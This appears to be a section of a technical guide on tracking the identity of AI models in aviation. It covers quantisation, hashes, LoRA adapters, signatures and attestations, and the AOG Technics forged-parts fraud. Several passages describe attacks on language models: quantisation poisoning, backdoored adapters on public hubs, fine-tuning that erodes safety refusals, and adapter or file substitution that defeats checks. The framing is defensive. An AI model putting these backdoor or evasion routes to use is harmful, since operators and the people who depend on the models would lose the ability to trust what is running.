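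EASA describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Until EASA finalizes it, a record that uses the terms "trained model" and "inference model" should cite Issue 02 by number. When the final version appears, the applicant should compare the definitions in the two issues.

### How quantisation changes a model

Quantisation is the step in the chain most likely to change what the model does. It stores the weights with fewer bits, so a host could shrink the assistant's files from 14 gigabytes to 3.5 by using 4 bits per weight. A real 4-bit file is slightly larger because it also stores scaling factors. If each group of 32 weights has its own 16-bit factor, that adds half a bit per weight and brings the file to about 3.9 gigabytes.

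Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose the software stores each weight in a group as a whole number from -8 to 7 and multiplies it by 0.01 when the model runs. A weight of 0.0237 becomes 2, and the model then computes with 0.02. Billions of other weights are rounded in the same way. Most of the errors are small and many cancel out, which is why quantised models still work.

The errors matter where the model was close to a different answer. A language model scores possible next words and usually picks one near the top. If the 16-bit assistant gave "valve" 41% and "sensor" 39%, a slight shift could reverse their order, and the rest of the answer would be about the sensor. Similarly, if the traffic detector has a cut-off of 0.50, a distant glider that scored 0.51 before quantisation might score 0.49 afterwards, and the pilot would get no alert.

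An average score can hide this. Take the assistant that named the right component in 460 of 500 past faults, and suppose the subcontractor ran that test on the 16-bit file while the host serves a 4-bit one. The airline repeats the test on the served file and gets 455. That looks like a loss of one percentage point, but the individual answers might show something else:

| | 4-bit file right | 4-bit file wrong |
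|---|---|---|
| 16-bit file right | 440 | 20 |
| 16-bit file wrong | 15 | 25 |

The answers for 35 faults have changed, with 20 now wrong that were right before and 15 now right that were wrong. The net loss of five could easily be chance, since 35 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about half the time. But if 12 of the 20 new errors concern hydraulics, the airline has a problem that the total score doesn't show. It should therefore keep the answer to every test question as well as the total.

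EASA's rules for applicants follow the same reasoning. Applicants set tolerances for the difference between the trained and inference models (IMP-01), then run the inference model on the test data and explain any divergence (IMP-08). Optimisations that affect behaviour go back to the learning stage for verification, while others can stay in the implementation stage. EASA names quantisation as an optimisation that may affect behaviour, but it also lists the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, as a permissible implementation step. The detector's 8-bit conversion could arguably fall into either category, and the choice should probably depend on whether the measured difference is within the tolerance.

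An attacker can also exploit quantisation by preparing weights that behave well at full precision but badly after someone compresses them. A test of the 16-bit file would miss this attack. Sharif lists "quantization poisoning" among the documented threats to AI systems in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

A 4-bit model can still be fit for use, but the airline needs to test the file its mechanics will use and include that file's hash in the approved configuration.

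### When to check

Checking hashes takes little enough computing to do often. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature, which covers the hashes, each time somebody uses the model, including when they upload it to a public site, choose it for an application or use it as the starting point for another model. For the assistant, the subcontractor should therefore have checked the base model before training an adapter on it.

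| Moment | What the check compares | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The delivered files against the supplier's manifest | A damaged download, a wrong release, a substitution on the way |
| Storage | The stored files against the operator's own record | Disk faults, and edits by anyone with access to the server |
| Loading | The files that the program opens against the approved configuration | An old copy, or a conversion that nobody recorded |
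| In service | The installed files against the approved configuration, at set intervals | Changes since loading, and machines that missed an update |

Checking hashes in service is useful even if nobody suspects tampering. Suppose an operator has 40 light aircraft with the traffic detector, and the manufacturer releases a new model for it. Reading the hash from each aircraft at its next inspection might show that three still have the old file, even if mechanics had logged all 40 as updated.

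Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, treats any mismatch between two manifests as a sign that the model's integrity is compromised. Loading software should do the same and refuse to run the model. Investigators will often find an ordinary cause, such as an interrupted download or a temporary file left in the folder. They should keep the mismatched files until they know the cause, because a fresh download would destroy the evidence of a real substitution.

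### How checks go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to hash only the downloaded model. For example, a vendor's engineer confirms that the 14-gigabyte download matches the publisher's manifest and files the result. The host then converts the model to 4 bits and runs the assistant from the converted copy. The recorded hash is correct for the download, but it doesn't identify the weights the assistant uses to answer mechanics' questions.

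Some serving software can quantise a model as it loads it. The file on disk is then still the approved 16-bit file and its hash matches, but the computer calculates with 4-bit numbers in memory. The approved configuration therefore has to include the loading settings as well as the hashes. If one program checks the file and another loads it a few minutes later, someone could replace the file in between, so the loading program should do the check itself.

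Many operators also take the expected hash from the same web page as the file. This catches corrupted downloads, but an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns in a draft advisory on software updates that recent incidents show that build pipelines and update delivery systems are attractive targets. The operator should get the hash by a separate route, such as a document attached to the contract, or rely on a signature it can verify independently.

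The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to release hashes for the model components they share so that recipients can verify authenticity, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*. The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that it builds on the UK code. An operator can cite both if a vendor calls a request for hashes unusual. However, a hash helps verify authenticity only if the recipient already trusts the source of the hash.

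Software should compare all 64 characters of a hash. People sometimes compare only the first eight, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough that an attacker with an ordinary computer can keep altering a file until those eight match. The airline should also compute the reference hash at the time of the tests. If it first hashes the assistant's files a month later, its checks cannot detect changes made during that month.

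### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that two files contain identical bytes. It doesn't show who made them, which is what a signature is for, or that they are safe. If someone tampered with the training images so that the traffic detector ignores a certain type of aircraft, the faulty model will still have a valid hash, and every aircraft in the fleet will pass the check.

Identical files can also give different outputs on different machines. EASA notes that graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, may process work in an order that varies from run to run. Mathematical libraries differ too. Under objective IMP-07, applicants assess such differences unless they verify the model completely on the target platform. This is manageable for the detector, which runs on one fixed computer. It is harder for the assistant, because a cloud host may have several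 generations of chips and move the assistant between them within a day.

With a hosted model such as the assistant, the airline has no files to hash. The host could compute a hash or copy one from a web page and send it, but a different model could still be answering the mechanics. Sharif's draft proposes signing every output to tie it to a model version, its training data and the deployment configuration. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard. Even with such signatures, the airline would rely on the host's software to sign for the model that actually ran. Without access to the host's machines, the airline can only compare the model's answers over time.

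## Recording adapters and other changes to a base model

The hashes of a base model still match after someone adds an adapter to it. For the maintenance assistant, the airline therefore has to identify the base model, the adapter and the settings that join them together.

### How a small file changes a large model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. In full fine-tuning, engineers continue training all of them and end up with a new set of files as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. It leaves the original matrices alone and trains a small correction to some of them:

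W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one weight matrix of the base model, and W′ is the matrix that replaces it in the adapted model. A and B are much smaller matrices, and training changes only these. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The engineers choose the rank r, which limits how complicated the correction BA can be, and the number α, which helps set the correction's strength.

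If r is 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, compared with 16.8 million in W. An adapter that corrects four such matrices in each of 32 layers, or 128 matrices in total, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter file is about 34 megabytes, roughly 1/400 the size of the 14-gigabyte base model.

The file is small, but multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W. Adding it changes nearly every entry in the 128 matrices, which is about 2.1 billion of the 7 billion weights. The other weights stay the same, but their inputs change because each layer works on the output of the one before.

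The scaling factor α/r needs its own entry in the record because it depends on a separate configuration file. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a widely used adapter library, also describes a variant that uses α/√r. If α and r are both 16, the original formula multiplies the correction by 1 and the variant by 4. One setting switches between them, so someone could quadruple the adapter's effect without changing the hash of its weights file.

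### Merged adapters and adapters loaded at run time

A vendor can add the correction to the base weights once and save the result. Hugging Face suggests this to avoid the delay of loading two sets of weights. The merged model is again about 14 gigabytes, its hash matches neither the publisher's file nor the adapter, and nothing in the weights is labelled as an adapter. Sometimes only the merged file is public. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics model from NVIDIA, built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

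Engineers can use the formula to check a merged file. If they subtract the base weights from the merged weights, the difference should be zero outside the matrices that the adapter corrects. Within each of those matrices, its rank should be at most r, apart from rounding errors. If they also have the adapter, they can repeat the merge and compare the results.

The alternative is to keep the adapter separate and apply the correction during each calculation. One copy of the base model can then serve many customers, each with its own adapter. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, each request includes the adapter's name in the field that normally holds the model's name. The server can process requests for the base model and several adapters in parallel. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the company's serving software can load and unload adapters without restarting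 and fetch them from a local disk, cloud storage or a public hub.

A host can replace the assistant's adapter between two questions without any interruption that a mechanic might notice. The request identifies the adapter only by name, so the host could load a new file under the old name. The vendor's software could also send the base model's name by mistake instead of the adapter's, and mechanics would get fluent answers from a model that had not been trained on any maintenance records. A check on the base files would pass in both cases, and the airline would struggle to detect either problem from the answers alone.

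vLLM's documentation warns that loading adapters at run time carries security risks and doesn't belong in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. The airline can ask whether the host has this feature switched on, and who can use it.

### The combined identity

The record has to cover everything that determines how the base model and its adapters combine.

| Item | What to record | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
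|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hashes of all its files, and the numerical precision | A different version under the same family name |
| Adapter | Hashes of its weights and its configuration | A new file under the old name |
| Scaling | α, r and the formula | The same adapter at a different strength |
| Number and order of adapters | Each adapter's hash, in sequence | An extra adapter, or a changed sequence |
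| Merge method | Separate or merged, with the tool, method and settings | Different weights from the same ingredients |
| Prompt template | Hash of the exact text and layout | Questions in a form that the model did not see in training |
| Training data | Version, dates, aircraft types and anything left out | A fleet type that the data never covered |
| Responsible party | Company, date, and the model or adapter it started from | An earlier adapter from an unknown source |

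As with a manifest, the hash of a file that lists these entries can identify the whole combination. For the training itself, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a longer list that includes the training scripts, software versions, random seeds and hardware. A signed attestation would tie each claim to the adapter's hash.

The merge method can matter as much as the choice of adapters. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On 1,319 school-level mathematics problems, the base model alone scored 70.7%. Adding the four adapters at full strength reduced the score to 60.3%, while adding the same adapter files at half strength gave 70.5%.

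The order of corrections makes no difference when they are simply added, apart from rounding. It does matter for methods that adjust each new correction to fit those already in place, one of which Aharon and colleagues also tried. Their work also shows that the prompt template matters. A version of the Mistral model scored 4.3% on a programming test, compared with its published score of about 30%, and they attribute the gap to the handling of its chat template.

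Ordinary adapter files often leave out part of this identity. In a forum thread, *I wonder how to merge my PEFT adapter with the base model*, a user posted a typical configuration. It identifies the base model by a path on a public site, but the revision field is empty, so the configuration doesn't tie the adapter to one saved state of that model. The path also ends in "bnb-4bit", which marks a compressed copy. Anyone who combined this adapter with the full-precision model would have a pair that the adapter's maker may never have tested.

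### Why a new base version needs new tests

Suppose the publisher of the assistant's base model releases a new version, in which the matrix W becomes W + D. If the vendor keeps the old adapter, the assistant runs on W + D + (α/r)BA, although the subcontractor trained A and B to correct W alone. The airline tested W + (α/r)BA on 500 past faults and the publisher tested W + D, but nobody has tested all three terms together. The two sets of results can't be added to predict how the combination will perform.

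The new pair might do better than the old one, but it can also do much worse. Aharon and colleagues collected one adapter whose public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, while its configuration file listed Llama 3 as its base. When they added it to their four-adapter combination, the mathematics score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to the wrong base version, which is probably a large part of the explanation. However, the adapter's correction was also nearly three times the size of the next largest, and they report no test of it on Llama 3, so it may just have been a poor adapter.

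They also tried to catch the problem with ten short prompts, comparing the model's next words with and without the adapter. The mismatched adapter looked normal because its effect was within the range of the four sound ones. An airline that asked the assistant only a few questions after a base change could be falsely reassured in the same way. The airline should repeat all 500 faults and compare the individual answers. The same applies if the subcontractor retrains the adapter for the new base, since both the base and the adapter have then changed.

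Mismatches are common on public hubs. Aharon and colleagues took 80 adapters from search results for two models, and only 6 passed two simple checks. The configuration had to name exactly the right base version, and the adapter had to change the weights by more than a trivial amount. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named another base. Many of these would work properly on the base they name, so the figure measures how easily a user can pick the wrong adapter, not how many adapters are defective. Another 11 changed almost nothing. A vendor could install an adapter like that, record its hash correctly and sell the result as a specialised maintenance model, even though its answers would be essentially the base model's.

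### What fine-tuning can take away

In research on language models, "safety" usually means that a model refuses harmful requests. Developers train this behaviour into a model before releasing it, but later training can weaken it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe this weakening as a critical failure because it occurs even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. They think most well-intentioned developers are unaware of it.

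Studies since then have found the same in other kinds of model. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate at which audio models complied with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026). The 87% is a worst case, because the researchers chose the recordings that were closest to harmful material. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data restored only part of the lost safety behaviour.

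One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises from earlier work, is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. Later training can easily overwrite these effects, so screening the data for harmful content is not enough. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites evidence that models can pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits.

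This research matters to an airline, even though a mechanic is unlikely to ask the maintenance assistant for anything harmful, because training for one task changed behaviour that nobody meant to change. Training can also weaken ordinary abilities. When Aharon and colleagues tested a mathematics adapter on its own, it raised the score on one set of mathematics problems by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the score on another by almost five. The subcontractor's adapter might similarly improve the assistant's diagnoses but make it less likely to cite the manual or flag questions it can't answer. The airline has to test for this itself, because none of these studies did.

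An airline will probably have to write its own safety tests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) examined public models adapted for medicine, law and finance. It used an existing safety test for medicine, but had to compile 201 questions for law and 142 for finance. An airline's set might include faults with no answer in the manual, superseded procedures and questions about aircraft it doesn't operate.

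Fraser and colleagues also found that safety scores varied surprisingly with seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Two adapters that the subcontractor makes from the same recipe may therefore behave differently, so the test results for one don't carry over to the other.

The traffic detector has no adapter, but its manufacturer might continue training the model on more pictures of gliders, which would change the whole weights file. The record should then identify the parent model by its hash and describe the added pictures, and the engineers should repeat the tests on helicopters and airliners as well as gliders.

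### Harmful adapters on public hubs

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters uploaded by users, and that people often put them into service after only a quick check. It also shows that an adapter can carry a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to particular inputs. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), no institution reviews adapters before people use them, and inspecting the weights directly rarely exposes a backdoor. A harmful adapter can also do its advertised job well, so good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence that it is safe.

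Automated screening looks promising. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 weight statistics and trained a simple classifier to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier correctly identified every adapter in the test set, across three model families, without running the models. But those models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a classifier trained on known kinds of poisoning may miss a new kind.

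None of these studies measured how many public adapters are harmful. The assistant's adapter comes from a paid subcontractor, which reduces the risk, but the subcontractor could have started from a public adapter and trained it further. The record should therefore name the starting point.

### When the history is missing

Records of which model was built from which are often incomplete. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. The links come from tags that publishers add, so a tree leaves out any model whose publisher didn't name its parent.

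Documentation also becomes thinner with each generation. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording indicates that they were written automatically. The licence changed in 15% of the parent-child pairs, usually to looser terms, which the original publisher may not have allowed. An airline that reads only the last card in the chain could therefore be wrong about both the model's origin and the airline's own rights.

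Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of all models had a model card, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that over 60% had none. The two studies took their counts at different times and may have defined a card differently, so neither figure is firm. Laufer and colleagues also found that nearly every model with a declared relative had a card, though some cards were only a few characters long.

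### Testing whether one model derives from another

If the records are missing or doubtful, statistical tests can provide some evidence of descent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models and read the replies. It has four steps:

1. The tester picks random prompts whose next word is hard to guess.
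2. It sends them to the model in question, to the suspected parent and to a set of unrelated "control" models.
3. It counts how often the model in question gives the same next word as each of the others.
4. It reports descent only if the match with the suspected parent is significantly higher than the match with every control.

Suppose the assistant's model matches its declared base on 42% of 3,000 prompts, and the closest control on 39%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the base's favour would occur about 1% of the time. The method uses a stricter threshold when there are more controls, to keep the overall risk of a chance finding at 5%.

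Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total. When the tester had to pick the parent from a list, using 3,000 prompts, the method found between 80% and 90% of the real derivations, and between 90% and 95% of its positive verdicts were right. Nearly all its positive verdicts were right when the tester only had to confirm or reject one named parent. This is the airline's task, since the vendor has declared a base model.

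The verdicts depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of positive verdicts were correct. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real link, and two independent models for the same specialist field can look related. The trials did not cover cases where a company deliberately disguises a model's origin. They also tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters, and the assistant has 7 billion.

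*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the weights of both models instead. Training starts from random numbers, so the internal units of two separately trained models would line up only by chance. Fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both models.

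The researchers applied the method to 21 models of the same design, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It still worked on a model after further training on 750 billion tokens. In a harder check, it correctly didn't flag as related two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

This version gives exact probabilities, but it requires both models to have the same design, and someone can defeat it by deliberately disguising a model. A second version works on models with different designs and withstood the disguises that Zhu and colleagues tried. Its probabilities are not mathematically guaranteed, but they behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs. Neither version shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

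*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a set of a model's likely relatives at a stated level of confidence. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to rebuild the family tree, but assumes that no intermediate model is missing. That assumption would not hold for the assistant if the subcontractor had kept earlier versions private.

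An airline could use the prompt test to check the vendor's statement about the base model if the vendor allows questions that bypass its own system prompt and filters. If the vendor hands over the weights, the airline can use the stronger test. A positive result would support the claimed family but wouldn't identify the version, and Aharon and colleagues blamed the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 for the collapse in their mathematics scores.

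## Signing releases and checking signatures

Statistical tests of a model's ancestry are useful when its history is missing, but a signature made at release is better evidence. Anyone who later receives the files can use it to check which company approved them and whether they have changed since. For the maintenance assistant, the publisher would ideally sign the base model, the subcontractor the adapter, and the vendor the complete release.

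### From a folder of files to a verified release

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that can be verified with the public key, and verification fails if the signed bytes change. A signature on the manifest covers every file whose hash is in it, so the signer doesn't need to sign gigabytes of weights directly.

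If the subcontractor signed its adapter with OpenSSF's model-signing tool, the work would go as follows:

1. The tool builds the manifest in a standard layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
2. The subcontractor signs the manifest.
3. It publishes the signature in a separate file, along with the manifest and the material for checking it. The adapter's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any model format.
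4. Before loading the adapter, the host checks that the signer is one the vendor has approved for it.
5. The host checks the signature on the manifest.
6. The host checks the files on its disk against the manifest and refuses to load the adapter if anything differs.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by staff of Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies, also puts the identity check first. This step is the easiest to leave out, but without it the host learns only that somebody signed the files, and an attacker can sign a tampered adapter as easily as the subcontractor can sign the real one. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the expected identity and the service that authenticates it. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, tells users to check for the identity granite.preview@ibm.com.

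The recipient also needs a trustworthy source for that identity or key. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate all from NVIDIA's catalogue service. As with a reference hash, an airline should get the certificate by a separate route. It can then store the certificate and use it to check every later release.

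A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature would be valid on a model that somebody had altered a week earlier.

Checking takes little time if the software hashes the files as they arrive. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed downloads of 14 gigabytes, the size of the assistant's base model. A plain download took 190.3 seconds, and a download with hashing took 190.4. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards raised the total to 203.6 seconds, and with 140 gigabytes the separate pass added 53%. These times don't include the signature check itself, which takes no longer for a bigger model.

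### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, a company creates a key pair and uses it for years. Anyone who copies the private key can sign as the company until somebody notices, so the company has to store it safely, replace it periodically and tell every recipient if it leaks. Google, which helped write the signing tool, recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer doesn't want to manage keys.

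To use Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address or the identity of an automated build service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new public key to that account. The signer signs the manifest and discards the private key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so anyone can later confirm that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid.

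| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | The private key, for years | The login account |
| What the recipient must know | The public key or certificate | The account name and the login provider |
| How the signer can find misuse | Usually only when a bad file turns up | By watching the log for signatures it didn't make |
| Network access for signing | Not needed | Needed |
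| Best fit among the two examples | Traffic detector | Maintenance assistant |

Anyone can see in the log that a certain account signed something on a certain date, and a subcontractor may not want competitors to know how often it ships. The log also doesn't record the delivery route. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two registries carries the same signature in both, so the airline has to record separately where it got its copy.

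Sigstore suits the assistant because the host is always online. It is a poor fit for a hangar without a network connection or for the computer in a light aircraft. A computer can check a Sigstore signature offline if the signature file includes proof of the log entry and the computer has a stored copy of Sigstore's root keys. But somebody has to keep that copy current on every machine, and the operator would depend on a public service that it doesn't control. Kliukovkin's design uses keys or certificates for isolated sites, though its reason, that checking a Sigstore signature means contacting the public services, is slightly too strict.

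For the traffic detector, the manufacturer should probably sign with a long-lived key and store the matching certificate in the equipment that loads the software. The manufacturer can keep the private key in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. The signing tool supports such devices, according to OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*.

An operator that receives Sigstore-signed files for use at an isolated site could check the signature at a connected base, then sign the same manifest with its own long-lived key, which the hangar equipment recognises. The operator should also keep the original signature, because its own shows only that it accepted the files.

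### What attestations add

A signature on a manifest ties a company to a set of files but doesn't show how the company made them. An attestation puts the files' hashes and a claim about the files under one signature. The usual format is the in-toto statement, named after the open-source project that designed it. Its subject lists the files and their hashes, and its predicate contains the claim. Because the signature covers both, nobody can move a good test result from one adapter to another.

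SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for claims about how a piece of software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the builder and includes the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything the build used. SLSA also grades how far a reader can rely on the record. At build level 1 the record exists, at level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service is hardened so that the people who start a build can't forge its record.

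The assistant's adapter could have these attestations:

| Question | What the attestation would contain | Who should sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained it? | The company, the training service and the date | The training service, automatically |
| From which inputs? | Hashes of the base model, the maintenance records and the training scripts | The training service |
| With which tests? | Hash of the test set, the settings and every answer | The airline or an independent laboratory |
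| How did the host convert it? | Hashes before and after, the tool and its settings | The host |

The last column matters because an attestation is only a claim by its signer. In what the Coalition for Secure AI calls the claimant model, the recipient decides whether to trust the signer, then believes the claim, and trusts the signer less if the claim turns out to be false. The subcontractor is well placed to know which records it trained on, but it has a commercial interest in its own test scores.

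Engineers can check a SLSA record for ordinary software by building the program again and comparing the results. This seldom works for training, which is expensive and rarely gives exactly the same weights twice. It can work for compression, but only with a complete record. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running compressed models locally. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

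Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild compressed files from four repositories that did disclose their other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out one missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit. The publishers could have made their files checkable by documenting these details in a few more lines.

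A signature on the compressed file doesn't solve this problem, because a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of its inputs, so that anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. The assistant's host could do the same when it shrinks the base model to 4 bits. Repeating the conversion wouldn't expose an original model that someone had designed to misbehave after honest compression.

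### A gate that checks the claims

Tan and colleagues propose acting on attestations through a gate that every model, adapter and dataset must pass before training or deployment. Besides the training details, the gate checks release claims: the file format, any embedded code, security scan results, a test summary and the permissions the model needs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons.

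In their worked example, a model from a public site has no signer and comes in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can repackage it in a safe format or ask for a signature. If a trial load in an isolated environment shows unexpected network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

The proposal is a four-page position paper that reports no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against compromised software packages, malicious model files and models with backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. They expect backdoors to be the hardest to catch. Even untested, quarantine is a useful idea for an airline. If the subcontractor's next adapter arrived unsigned, the airline could keep the approved one in service while the vendor obtained a signature, instead of choosing between an unidentified file and no assistant.

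### How widely publishers sign models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and says it was the first major model hub to do this. Its signature on Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published that copy, so an airline that wants proof of Meta's role needs evidence from Meta.

Other publishers are more tentative. IBM calls its model signing experimental and warns that changes might break users' tools. In *Model Transparency*, Red Hat labels its version of the signing tool a "Tech Preview". Google's model site, Kaggle, worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

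The best count for public hubs is from 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered 2.02 million saved changes to models on Hugging Face that year. About 1,240 were signed, fewer than one in a thousand, and only 296 of those had valid signatures. Over the same year, 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a library of Java software, were signed, because Maven Central requires signatures. The count predates OpenSSF's model-signing format and covered a different kind of signature, so the share today may be higher. Even so, the gap between the two sites suggests that publishers sign when a site requires it.

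*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) also describes signatures over whole releases as rare on open model hubs. Its attack altered a template outside the signed files, and a signature over the complete release would have stopped it. Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. An airline should therefore expect to ask for signatures by contract and to set up the checks itself.

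### Signed aircraft software and release certificates

Aviation already signs some of its software. The airline industry's ARINC equipment standards define the format of the software parts that mechanics load onto aircraft. ARINC 665 includes a checksum that detects accidental damage, and ARINC 835 describes how suppliers digitally sign the parts. Some newer airliners check the signatures on board before accepting a part.

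The manufacturer can deliver the traffic detector's model the same way, as a file inside a signed part. A separate signing scheme for the weights would bring the manufacturer little benefit and give mechanics a second procedure to learn. The assistant can't be delivered this way because nobody loads it onto an aircraft.

The equivalent record for physical parts is the authorised release certificate, such as EASA Form 1 or the FAA's Form 8130-3. In it, an approved organisation declares that a part conforms to its approved design or that maintenance staff have repaired it correctly. The certificate travels with the part, often as paper or a scanned image, so a buyer can't detect a good forgery just by reading it.

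### The forged certificates of AOG Technics

Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala exploited this weakness through AOG Technics, the British parts trader he ran from his home in Surrey. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, the company sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates for £6.9 million between January 2019 and July 2023. Most were for the CFM56, the engine of many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s.

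Zamora altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also made false shipping records to suggest that AOG had bought parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran, and invented employees to sign emails and documents. One of these employees was called "Johnny Rico", according to Henrys's report from court, *Former DJ jailed after selling £7 million of counterfeit aircraft parts*.

The fraud ended in 2023 when an airline asked Safran whether the certificate for one AOG part was authentic. Safran found that it was fake and alerted the authorities. British, American and European regulators issued safety alerts, and airlines grounded aircraft around the world. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and in February 2026 Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

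Known losses were £39.3 million, more than five times the parts' sale price. American Airlines, which had never bought from AOG, found the parts in 28 of its engines and bore over £21 million of the losses. In AI supply chain terms, AOG was a fourth party to American Airlines, so checks on the airline's own vendors might not have found it.

The false certificates went undetected for years, until someone asked the supposed issuer about them. Digital signatures automate that check, since a mechanic's computer can verify a certificate against Safran's public key in a second. But the computer must get the key from Safran and accept only Safran's signature. If airlines had accepted any valid signature, Zamora could have signed the certificates in AOG's name and they would have passed.

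### How signature checks fail

A file can have a valid signature from the right company and still be the wrong file. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed version, or a different model signed by the same company. The assistant's host might then load last year's adapter, with its known errors, and the signature check would still pass. The acceptance rule therefore has to specify the model's name and version as well as its signer.

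In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, attackers added malicious code in the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but no method of key storage would have prevented it. An operator also needs evidence about the build, which SLSA's higher levels are meant to provide.

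After a leak, the company has to revoke the key, which means declaring it no longer valid. This helps only if recipients find out. On PyPI, the main public library of Python software, 18.5% of the signatures from 2023 belonged to revoked keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. For another 23.4%, nobody could find the public key. The problem is harder in an isolated hangar, where equipment will keep accepting a stolen key until somebody brings news of the revocation. The operator could deliver a signed, dated revocation list with every software update and set the loading equipment to reject any list older than, say, 60 days.

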